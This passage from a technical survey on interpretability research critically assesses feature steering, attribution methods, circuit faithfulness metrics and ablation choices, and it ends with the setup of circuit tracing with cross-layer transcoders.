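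Danilov and colleagues ran a stricter test on 11 of the features most important to their argument, which made text more literary when amplified and more like an assistant's when suppressed. They steered at a quarter and a half of the typical peak activation and measured how far the model's internal state moved along a line from the assistant to the personas. They then subtracted the movement expected of a random SAE feature with the same alignment to the line. At the layer where each feature's effect was largest, the states produced by amplifying and suppressing it were 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations further apart than expected. The upper end of that range is good evidence, but the lower end is weak because about a sixth of random features would exceed one standard deviation by chance, even without picking the best layer.

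### Controls for a sound test

These examples suggest five controls:

- Random directions. The experimenter makes the same edit with random directions, or preferably with random SAE features, which are more like the feature in question.
- Matched size. The control edits should change the activation vector by about as much as the real edit. Otherwise a feature may seem important only because it fires strongly.
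- Held-out prompts. The prompts used to choose a feature or a steering strength should not also be used to score it. Wu and colleagues choose the strength on five instructions and score it on another five.
- Both signs. If amplifying a feature raises an output, suppressing it should usually lower it. When both edits push the output the same way, they may simply be disrupting the model. A suppression without any effect is harder to interpret, because of backups.
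- Unrelated outputs. The experimenter also measures things that the edit should leave alone, such as fluency or other facts about the same subject.

*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for separating a model's knowledge of one attribute from its knowledge of others, is built around this last control. For example, a model completes "The city of Paris is located in the country of" with "France". The experimenter runs the same prompt with Tokyo in place of Paris, then copies the values of selected features from the Tokyo run into the Paris run. If those features encode only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French and its continent as Europe. A method must both change the country and preserve the other attributes, because copying everything the model represents about Tokyo would also change the language, and doing nothing would leave the country unchanged.

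The original *RAVEL* benchmark compared five families of methods on Llama2-7B. A version of distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn which part of the activation space carries an attribute, performed best. For SAEs, *SAEBench* instead learns a mask that selects the features to copy. When Hoang and colleagues ran this procedure for the country attribute, it selected 12,900 of about 65,000 features in a ReLU SAE, and 2,828 and 3,654 in two other types of SAE. Many of these features probably concern particular countries or phrasings. A good score on *RAVEL* can depend on thousands of features and doesn't show that any one of them is "the country feature".

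### Comparing attributions with measured effects

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether several attribution methods predict the effects of interventions on SAE features. The experiments used GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7. The texts were single sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 dataset, each labelled positive or negative.

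They first trained a classifier, or probe, to predict the label from the SAE features active at the last token. One version was linear (76% accurate), and the other was a small neural network that used 116 of the features (74%). SHAP, integrated gradients and a simple gradient method then divided the probe's output among the features. For a linear probe, all three give the same attribution,

$$w_j\,(x_j - \mu_j)$$

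where $w_j$ is the probe's weight for feature $j$, $x_j$ is the feature's activation, and $\mu_j$ is its average over 100 background sentences. Only the neural network therefore allows a real comparison. For that probe, the rank correlations between methods were 0.42 (SHAP and gradient), 0.62 (SHAP and integrated gradients) and 0.80 (integrated gradients and gradient).

To measure causal effects, Xie and Al-Moubayed intervened on the same features in GPT-2 and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". They then calculated two correlations between these changes and the attributions. The importance correlation ignores signs and shows whether features with large attributions have large effects. The direction correlation keeps the signs, so it also shows whether the attributions predict the direction of the change. The table gives both correlations for steering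 at the last token, with attributions averaged over 2,000 sentences. An asterisk marks correlations that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Probe | Attribution method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient (identical) | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
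| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Neural network | Size of probe weights | −0.01 | not applicable |

The three methods agreed with one another at up to 0.80, but they predicted the size of the effects at 0.28 at best and didn't predict their direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is no substitute for an intervention. This seems right, since all three methods explained the same probe and would share any error that came from it.

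The importance correlations are weak and easy to miss in a small sample. When Xie and Al-Moubayed steered at every token, no correlation for the neural network remained significant. They also repeated that test on ten random draws of 20 features. The average importance correlation for the linear probe was again 0.26, but no single draw gave a significant result after correction, and one published draw gave −0.08.

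Sampling noise explains the direction result more simply than a failure of SHAP does. For the linear probe, averaging the formula above over 2,000 sentences gives the feature's weight times the difference between its average value in those sentences and in the background sample. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly noise and its sign is nearly random. A feature for praise could get a negative score because the background sample happened to contain slightly more praise. The raw probe weights keep their signs, and they did predict direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

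Scores for individual sentences avoid this averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed used ablation on 100 sentences to compare each sentence's own SHAP scores with the averaged ones. With the linear probe, the sentence's own scores predicted importance much better (0.41, against −0.27 for the averaged scores). But many features with high average scores were off in any given sentence, so ablating them did nothing. Among features active in the sentence, the advantage disappeared (0.20 against 0.29), and with the neural network the averaged scores were clearly better (0.08 against 0.37).

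Among active features, the sentence's own scores still predicted direction better than the averaged scores, with correlations of 0.14 against −0.31 for the linear probe and 0.09 against −0.44 for the neural network. Xie and Al-Moubayed infer that importance and direction are separate properties and need separate tests. Testing them separately is sensible, but these figures don't show that SHAP predicts direction well within a sentence. The correlations for the sentence's own scores are low, and most of the gap comes from the negative correlations for the averaged scores. The same averaged scores apply to all 100 sentences, so one unlucky background sample could have produced much of the pattern.

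#### Adding and deleting sentiment

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that the cause of any change in output was known. They deleted the only sentiment word from some sentences and added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to neutral ones. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved the expected way in 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions. They then measured how well the attributions identified the features whose activations had changed, using AUROC, the probability that a changed feature ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one (0.5 by chance). SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions.

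They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. The position of the edit could also explain the difference. The experiment reads features only at the last token, where the inserted clause is, while a deleted word may be anywhere in the sentence.

The insertion score is also less impressive than it looks, because the averaged attributions reached 0.792 too. They rank the features in the same order for every sentence, so they cannot show what changed in a particular one. Every insertion used the same template, so mostly the same features probably changed each time, and a fixed ranking could include them near the top. Each sentence's own attributions were somewhat better than the averaged ones at predicting how much each feature contributed to an insertion's effect (0.54 against 0.46).

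#### What the probe leaves open

The study's main limitation is that its attributions explain a probe, while its interventions change GPT-2. A probe can use any feature that predicts the label, including features that don't affect whether GPT-2 predicts "wonderful" or "awful". Those two words are also a narrow measure of sentiment. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, and its steering strength was calibrated on yet another measure.

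Zhang and Wang's results, described earlier, suggest that the problem is the probe. They took gradients of GPT-2's own output, and their estimates matched the true effects of single features almost perfectly in two layers. Xie and Al-Moubayed's results are therefore good evidence against substituting a probe's attributions for the model's, but much weaker evidence against gradients or SHAP in general.

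### Steering towards a labelled concept

AxBench tests whether steering with a feature produces the concept in its label. Wu and colleagues took 500 feature labels for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each label, they steered the model while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, was relevant to the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

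Averaged over the four layers, SAE steering scored 0.165, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. SAE steering also did worse than difference-in-means (0.239), one of the simplest alternatives, which steers along the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Some supervised methods did worse than SAE steering, such as steering along the direction of a linear probe (0.098).

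Wu and colleagues also used labelled examples to choose the SAE feature that best detected each concept. This raised the AUROC for detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, to 0.157, so features that better detected a concept were not better at causing it.

Arad and colleagues replied that the benchmark had used the wrong features. Their output score, introduced earlier, measures how much amplifying a feature promotes the tokens that its decoder direction favours. It takes a single run on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"). They repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B with only the features that scored at least 0.1:

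| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning of the activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of a few added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a learned steering direction) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
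| SAE, Arad and colleagues, selected features | 0.546 | 0.470 |

SAE steering with the selected features came close to LoRA at layer 20 and beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31. Only part of the improvement came from selection, because Arad and colleagues used different instructions and a different judge, and their scores were already higher before they selected features. At layer 31, these differences account for three quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470. The scores for the other methods are Wu and colleagues' published figures, so they come from the original judge and cover all 500 concepts, while the final row covers only concepts whose features passed the filter. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

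Later work also found that selecting features improves steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored them with the same procedure. Selecting features by output score raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.233 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.292 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.255 on Gemma-2-9B. Selecting them by the paper's own criterion, how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next token, raised the scores further, to 0.328, 0.399 and 0.289. These last figures are probably somewhat too high, because Wang and colleagues tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

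They also compared the SAEs' steering scores with their AutoInterp scores. SAEs with more interpretable features steered slightly better on average (a rank correlation of 0.30), but after selection the correlation was 0.08, which is consistent with zero. Because this compares whole SAEs, it doesn't show whether a clear label helps predict what an individual feature will do.

Poor labels may explain another part of the gap. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic labels, which they say tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract meanings. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labelled features with the tags that users had given to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They matched each feature to the tag whose posts activated it most selectively, removed features with very low output scores and kept the 50 best matches. Steering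 with these features nearly matched LoRA on the benchmark but scored below prompting. Even without the output-score filter, the features were surprisingly good at producing the concept in their label. Some features therefore both detect and promote the same concept, but the test can't show how common they are because it included only the best matches.

Discarding features that steer badly is sensible for controlling a model, but an attribution has to account for whichever features fired on the prompt. In a random sample of features from all layers of the two Gemma-2 models, Arad and colleagues found that even a low output-score threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. Many of the removed features may still affect the model through later features without promoting any particular word, and steering towards a labelled concept is a poor test of that role.

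### Whether a feature has the same effect in other contexts

The finding, mentioned earlier, that few features consistently push the output in one direction comes from a test in which Hoang and colleagues ablated each feature on up to 64 prompts where it was active. For each prompt $i$, they recorded the change in the logits of the whole vocabulary as a vector $\Delta_i$, then averaged the similarity between the directions of these changes over all pairs of prompts:

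$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

$C$ is 1 if every ablation changes the logits in the same direction, and near 0 if the directions are unrelated.

They applied this to the features that the *RAVEL* procedure had selected for the country attribute, leaving out those with measurable effects on fewer than eight prompts. Only 5 of 7,715 features in the ReLU SAE had effects that reliably pointed in one direction, and in the other two SAEs, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 did. The effects did show some low-dimensional structure for 14%, 36% and 30% of the features, respectively. Among 239 features selected for tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying, only three had effects in a single direction, and three more had effects confined to a few directions.

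Hoang and colleagues suggest that even a feature for a fact might behave this way because the effect of removing it could depend on what the sentence is about. Removing a feature for France, for example, could make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and "Spanish" in another.

The measure is strict, however, because it includes every word in the vocabulary. A feature could make "France" more likely on every prompt, but $C$ would still be low if its effects on thousands of other words varied. The mask also selected these features in groups of thousands, so many of them may have little effect individually. The results are strong evidence against treating a typical feature as a fixed control for the whole output. They don't show whether its effect on the word in its label is stable, which one could test by tracking that word's logit across prompts.

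## Testing whole circuits by removing everything else

An explanation of a model's behaviour usually involves several features and the connections between them. Ablating or steering the features one at a time doesn't show whether they produce the behaviour together. To test that, researchers keep the proposed features and connections, called a circuit, and remove everything else. If the circuit includes the parts that matter, the model should still give the same answers. The share of the behaviour that survives is the circuit's faithfulness score. A low score is good evidence that the circuit is missing something, but a high score is harder to interpret. The score depends on how the researcher removes the rest of the model, and very different circuits can score highly.

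### Building a sparse feature circuit

Marks and colleagues introduced circuits made of SAE features. For every layer of Pythia-70M, they trained one SAE on the attention output, one on the MLP output and one on the residual stream. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are features and SAE errors at particular token positions. Including the errors keeps the model's output unchanged.

To find the part of this graph that matters for a behaviour, they take three steps:

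1. They estimate the indirect effect of every node with integrated gradients, using pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent".
2. They average each node's effect over the pairs and keep the nodes whose average is above a threshold, whether positive or negative.
3. They estimate how much of the effect passes along each connection and keep the connections above a second threshold.

For a connection from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$, the estimate is

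$$\text{IE}_{u \to d} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u' - u)$$

where $u'$ is the value of $u$ on the other prompt. Suppose patching raises $u$ by 2, each unit of $u$ raises $d$ by 0.75, and each unit of $d$ raises the output measure by 0.2. The connection then gets a score of 0.3. Between the residual streams of two successive layers, part of the effect travels through the attention and MLP nodes in between. Marks and colleagues subtract that part so that they don't count it twice.

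This procedure keeps token positions separate, which makes sense only when all the prompts follow one template. For ordinary text, the procedure instead sums a feature's effects over all positions, so the circuit shows which features matter but not where. This version was used on thousands of automatically collected groups of similar predictions. In one group, where the next word was always "to", the circuit contained two separate mechanisms. One feature promotes "to" after words that take an infinitive, and another fires on the objects of verbs or prepositions and promotes "to" as the next word.

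### Scoring the circuit and what it leaves out

Let $m(M)$ be the average output measure for the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ the average when every node is ablated, and $m(C)$ the average when only the nodes outside the circuit $C$ are ablated. The faithfulness score is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the measure is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. The intact model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the circuit alone 3.3. The faithfulness score is then $(3.3 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 0.8$.

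Marks and colleagues use mean ablation, with a separate average for each token position. The ablated model therefore keeps the information that the prompts share, such as that a verb comes next, but loses what varies between them, such as whether the subject is singular or plural.

The completeness score applies the same formula to the circuit's complement, which is everything in the model except the circuit. The ideal score is 0. If ablating the circuit in the example lowers the measure to 1.2, completeness is $(1.2 - 0.5)/3.5 = 0.2$, so the rest of the model can still produce a fifth of the behaviour.

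Both scores are needed because components can be redundant. If the output is $\min(1, a+b)$ and both features are on, a circuit that contains only $a$ has a perfect faithfulness score of 1, but its complement, which contains $b$, also scores 1. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) makes the same point about real models, where other components may compensate for the loss of a circuit. It pairs faithfulness with a removal score called "kill", which reaches 1 when ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating all the candidate components.

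The whole model is perfectly faithful and complete, so the scores mean little unless the circuit is small. Researchers therefore usually vary the threshold and plot both scores against the number of nodes.

Marks and colleagues compute their scores by ablating nodes while leaving every connection between the remaining nodes in place. The scores therefore test the list of features in the circuit, but not the connections drawn between them.

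### Subject–verb agreement in a small model

Marks and colleagues tested their method on four kinds of sentence in which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. In the simplest, the verb follows the subject directly. In others, a phrase separates them, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have".

On average over the four kinds, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half of it. The completeness results were similar. Ablating a few nodes from a feature circuit eliminated the model's performance, but it took ablating hundreds of neurons to get the same effect.

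Marks and colleagues scored the circuits only from layer 2 onwards and left the earlier layers intact. The early layers mostly handle particular words, and the held-out prompts used different words from the prompts used to find the circuits. The scores are therefore evidence about how the model uses the subject's number, but much weaker evidence about how it detects that number.

The circuit that they examined by hand has a much lower faithfulness score, 0.21. It handles subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". They set a high threshold to limit the number of features they had to label, which left 86 nodes. The resulting diagram is easy to follow. Some features detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the relative clause and help carry the number to its end, where the model predicts the main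 verb. These 86 nodes may well take part in the computation, but on their own they reproduce only about a fifth of the behaviour. A reader who saw only the diagram would probably think it explained much more.

The comparison with neurons also depends on what counts as a neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the same agreement task to test Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundred times larger. An MLP layer first computes a long list of activations through a nonlinear function, then mixes them to produce its output. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of the activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of the entries of the output, which earlier work had used as the neuron baseline. They also replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching (RelP), a gradient method that treats the model's nonlinear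 steps as fixed multipliers. About 200 activations then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The models differ, so these results don't overturn the figures for Pythia-70M, but they make it unsafe to conclude from those figures that SAE features are the model's natural units and neurons are not.

### When a circuit needs its error nodes

The SAE errors in Pythia-70M accounted for only 1–15% of the variance of the activations, but Marks and colleagues found that ablating the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the maximum score that circuits of any size could reach. Ablating the errors in the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

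An error node is also much larger than a feature node. A feature is a single number, while an SAE error in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers that may contain any number of unidentified features. Counting this vector as one node makes a circuit look smaller than it is. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, so they also report scores without the errors.

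The errors could be necessary because they contain information about the subject's number that the SAE failed to capture, in which case the explanation is missing part of the mechanism. They could also contain something more general that the model needs for almost any task. Replacing them with averages at several layers in a row might then push the activations far enough from normal to disrupt everything. Measuring how much ablating the errors damages unrelated tasks would help distinguish these possibilities.

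However, ablating a few of the labelled features eliminated the behaviour even when all the errors stayed in place. So both the features and the residual-stream errors seem to be necessary, much as $a$ and $b$ are when the output is the product $ab$. In that case, there is no single correct answer to how much of the behaviour the features explain. A high faithfulness score for features and errors together shows that the circuit contains what the behaviour needs, but part of the circuit has no interpretation. The score without the error nodes tests whether the labelled features are sufficient.

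Errors can be much larger in bigger models. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured them in Gemma-2-2B with one SAE for the residual stream after each layer. On their prompts, the features left between 6% (at the first layer) and 53% (at layer 22) of the variance unexplained. They held the errors at their original values while ablating features, so the errors could act as a backup, as in the group ablations described earlier.

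### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Most of the evidence on how robust these scores are comes from circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers. The best-known example is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". "Interpretability in the Wild", which introduced the circuit, reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the correct name.

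Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit in several other ways. The original researchers had ablated heads at specific token positions, using averages. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Using values from another prompt instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating at every token position. The original hypothesis specified both connections and positions, so ablating individual connections at specific positions seems to fit it best. That test gave a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit favored the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

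The score also depends on whether one averages before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model prefers the correct name by 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit prefers it by 3.0 and 0.3. Averaging first gives $3.3/4.1$, or about 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives $(75\% + 300\%)/2$, or about 188%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method also gave much higher scores for the IOI circuit, and that a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore hide prompts where the circuit prefers the correct name far more strongly than the full model does, and others where the circuit fails.

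Subtracting the fully ablated model, as in the formula above, doesn't prevent this, because the denominator can still be small. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), 125 of 817 scores fell outside the range from 0 to 1, with extremes of −0.85 and 2.49. Most of the 817 came from testing a circuit on a different version of the task from the one used to find it.

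Some of these choices change what the test measures, as well as the score. Mean ablation preserves the information GPT-2 uses to predict that a name comes next, because a name comes next in every prompt in the set, while zero ablation removes it. A circuit that passes under mean ablation may therefore explain only how the model picks between names, and it might fail under zero ablation because it doesn't include the earlier step of predicting a name.

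Miller and colleagues show that this happens even when the program is known. They tested a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input, so resampling it changes nothing and the correct circuit under resampling leaves it out. Zeroing the connection destroys the position information, so the correct circuit under zero ablation includes it. Three discovery algorithms had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it.

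Leaving extra connections in place can also inflate a score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) scored circuits for copying a sequence in five Pythia models. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit than when they kept only the connections the algorithm had selected. The IOI result went in the opposite direction, so neither method is always more lenient. Inflation is a particular concern for sparse feature circuits because they are usually scored with all the connections between the chosen nodes kept.

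### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers could accept an unstable score if it still ranked circuits correctly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the ranking by comparing pairs of circuits of the same size.

They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the intact model's, measured by KL divergence. They then measured its behaviour on 100 new prompts, usually as the percentage of its answers that matched the intact model's. The score misranks a pair of circuits when the one with the better score behaves worse on the new prompts. For example, one circuit might agree with the model on 98% of the new prompts and another on 93%, while the second has the better score.

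In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues took published circuits for four tasks in pretrained models and replaced some of each circuit's parts with parts from outside it. They replaced as little as one part and as much as three quarters of the circuit. With resampling ablation, the score misranked 4.4–7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits, depending on the task. They ran the same test on ten tasks from InterpBench, a set of small models with known mechanisms, where the score misranked 0.7–16.3% of pairs.

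Changing the ablation had a much larger effect on some tasks. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 has to complete a range of years with an end year later than the start year. The score misranked 4.4% of pairs under resampling, 6.2% under mean ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation, which is no better than chance. The mistakes also became larger, with the average difference in behaviour between the two circuits in a misranked pair rising from 1.2 to 25.5 percentage points. But zero ablation did better than mean ablation when Geng and colleagues compared edited IOI circuits with the published one. The score misranked only 3.9% of those pairs under zero ablation, compared with 33.9% under mean ablation.

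The second experiment used circuits from four discovery algorithms, each run 30 times per task. EAP applies attribution patching to connections, and EAP-IG does the same with integrated gradients. ACDC patches connections one at a time and removes those with little effect, while Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four pretrained-model tasks and, in brackets, the average difference in behaviour in percentage points.

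| Algorithm | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The resampling rates of 13.2–24.4% are less alarming than they sound, because the circuits in a misranked pair differed by only one or two points on average, and 100 test prompts can't measure such a small difference precisely. Some reversals also occur because a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely overall and still give a different answer on a few prompts where two answers are nearly tied. Larger reversals are harder to dismiss. In the experiment with edited circuits, the difference was at least five points in 333 of 2,879 misranked pairs under resampling, and in 10,607 of 16,234 under zero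 ablation.

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The parts of a circuit receive inputs from the rest of the model, so replacing the rest also changes what those parts compute. A circuit may score well because it still works with the replacement values, even if it reproduces the model's normal behaviour less accurately.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the behaviour differed by at least half a point and the score ranked the worse circuit higher on both sets of prompts. They restored the intact model's values on some of the ablated connections and checked whether the score now ranked the better circuit higher. They tried up to 50 combinations of connections per pair on one set of prompts, then confirmed any success on the other. This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings, including 49 of the 50 that occurred under resampling. In 60 pairs, restoring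 about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

This is good evidence that the replaced inputs contribute to the errors, because the circuits didn't change. But the search was aimed at finding a reversal and had many chances to find one. It would help to know how often the same search could overturn a correct ranking. Restored values may also supply information that the circuit couldn't compute, which is why Geng and colleagues offer the method as a diagnostic rather than a better score.

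Geng and colleagues also used resampling to measure the behaviour that serves as their yardstick, so a score based on resampling is likely to agree with it more often than a score based on zero ablation. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% shows that the two ablations rank the same circuits very differently, but it isn't independent evidence that resampling ranks them correctly. The yardstick has some support, because the InterpBench reference circuits agreed with their models on 97–100% of answers, and agreement generally fell as edits replaced more of a circuit. However, on one pretrained-model task, completing Python documentation, the published circuit agreed with the model on only 34% of answers. Geng and colleagues also note that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

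None of these circuits contained SAE features, so the misranking rates don't apply to sparse feature circuits, though the cause probably does. An SAE's encoder computes each feature from the whole activation vector, so ablating earlier features and errors can change which of the circuit's own features fire. Matching circuits by size would also be harder, because one error node can hold far more information than one feature. Until someone runs the comparison with features, a small difference in faithfulness between two feature circuits is weak evidence that one is better, especially if their ranking changes with the ablation used.

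### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A circuit can also pass these tests because it contains parts that the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani checked for this by ablating each task's circuit and measuring the damage to other tasks. Their six tasks included addition, IOI and multiple-choice science questions.

Each prompt's circuit consisted of the 10% of units with the highest attributions. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the per-prompt circuits. This procedure was applied separately to whole components (attention heads and MLP layers), individual neurons and SAE features in Gemma-2-2B.

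| Gemma-2-2B | Components | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 91–100% | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

The component circuits were much the same across prompts, but ablating another task's circuit did just as much damage as ablating the task's own. The feature circuits were specific to their tasks, though few of their features recurred across prompts. They resembled the neuron circuits in both respects but were about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 units instead of 2,242.

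The specificity result is encouraging for SAE features because it shows that these circuits contain more than general-purpose components. The low recurrence is not necessarily a fault, since features often represent particular content, and a question about planets should involve different features from a question about plants. But low recurrence does mean that a single circuit diagram for a task may omit most of what matters on any given prompt.

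On the IOI task, for example, ablating the 256 features in its circuit left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which makes that name at least a hundred thousand times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. This is plausible, but the top 10% is more than a thousand features, so part of the difference could come from removing several times as many features.

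### Different circuits that pass the same tests

In the $\min(1, a+b)$ example, the circuit with only $a$ and the circuit with only $b$ both have perfect faithfulness scores, and neither can be made smaller. A discovery algorithm that removes unnecessary parts one at a time will keep whichever feature it happens to test last.

Makou and colleagues found evidence that this happens in trained models. In their copying task, a Pythia model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then later A B C again, and has to predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They ran ACDC three times for each of five conditions in each of five models, producing 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, as if the model had a separate mechanism for each.

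Further tests suggested that a single mechanism handles both rare and common tokens. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency range also helped on the others. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on tokens of the same frequency also produced different circuits, so a difference between two circuits is weak evidence that the model has two mechanisms. As a control, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and their method detected the difference. However, they compared only connections between components, so different features inside a component might still handle rare and common tokens.

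Circuits can also overlap in many of their parts and still differ in faithfulness, as Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* and Sheng and Fu (2026) recount in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. Sheng and Fu also found that the overlap can depend on how an algorithm breaks ties. They compared the ten most important attention heads in two versions of a transformer trained to write steps of mathematical proofs. The overlap was high when a fixed rule chose among heads with equal scores, but fell sharply when the choice was random.

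The attribution method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between component circuits as the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit. Circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Researchers also find multiple solutions when they search exhaustively. Makou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues that listed all the candidate explanations of toy networks. Several different circuits met the usual criteria, and so did several interpretations of what a circuit's parts represented.

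Causal abstraction is a more demanding framework, but the problem remains. A researcher writes the proposed mechanism as a short algorithm with named variables, then finds a map from the network's activations to those variables. Swapping activations between prompts should change the output as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions some map will pass this test for any network and any algorithm. They found perfect maps even for language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

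The test is therefore informative only if something limits the map. An SAE limits it by requiring each feature to correspond to a fixed direction in the activations. But researchers can train many SAEs on the same model, and these divide its activations in different ways. Researchers choose one of these SAEs before they calculate a circuit's faithfulness score, so a high score can't establish that the model itself uses that SAE's features.

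## Attribution graphs and the models that stand in for the original

The features in a sparse feature circuit describe a model's activations, so researchers must use gradients to estimate how one feature affects another through an MLP layer. Circuit tracing, a method from Anthropic, avoids this by replacing the MLP layers with transcoders, whose features affect one another additively. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call the result a replacement model and draw its computation on a prompt as an attribution graph. The full graph describes the replacement model exactly, but it describes the original only if the two models reach their outputs in the same way, and in some known cases they don't.

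### How circuit tracing works

In a well-known example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph contains a feature for Texas between the prompt and the answer, "Austin". When researchers replace the Texas feature with one for California, the model answers "Sacramento".

The graph comes from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which has a set of features for each layer. A feature reads the residual stream at its own layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $z^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

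$$z^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\bigr), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

where JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) is similar, but its features write only to their own layer. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Haiku.

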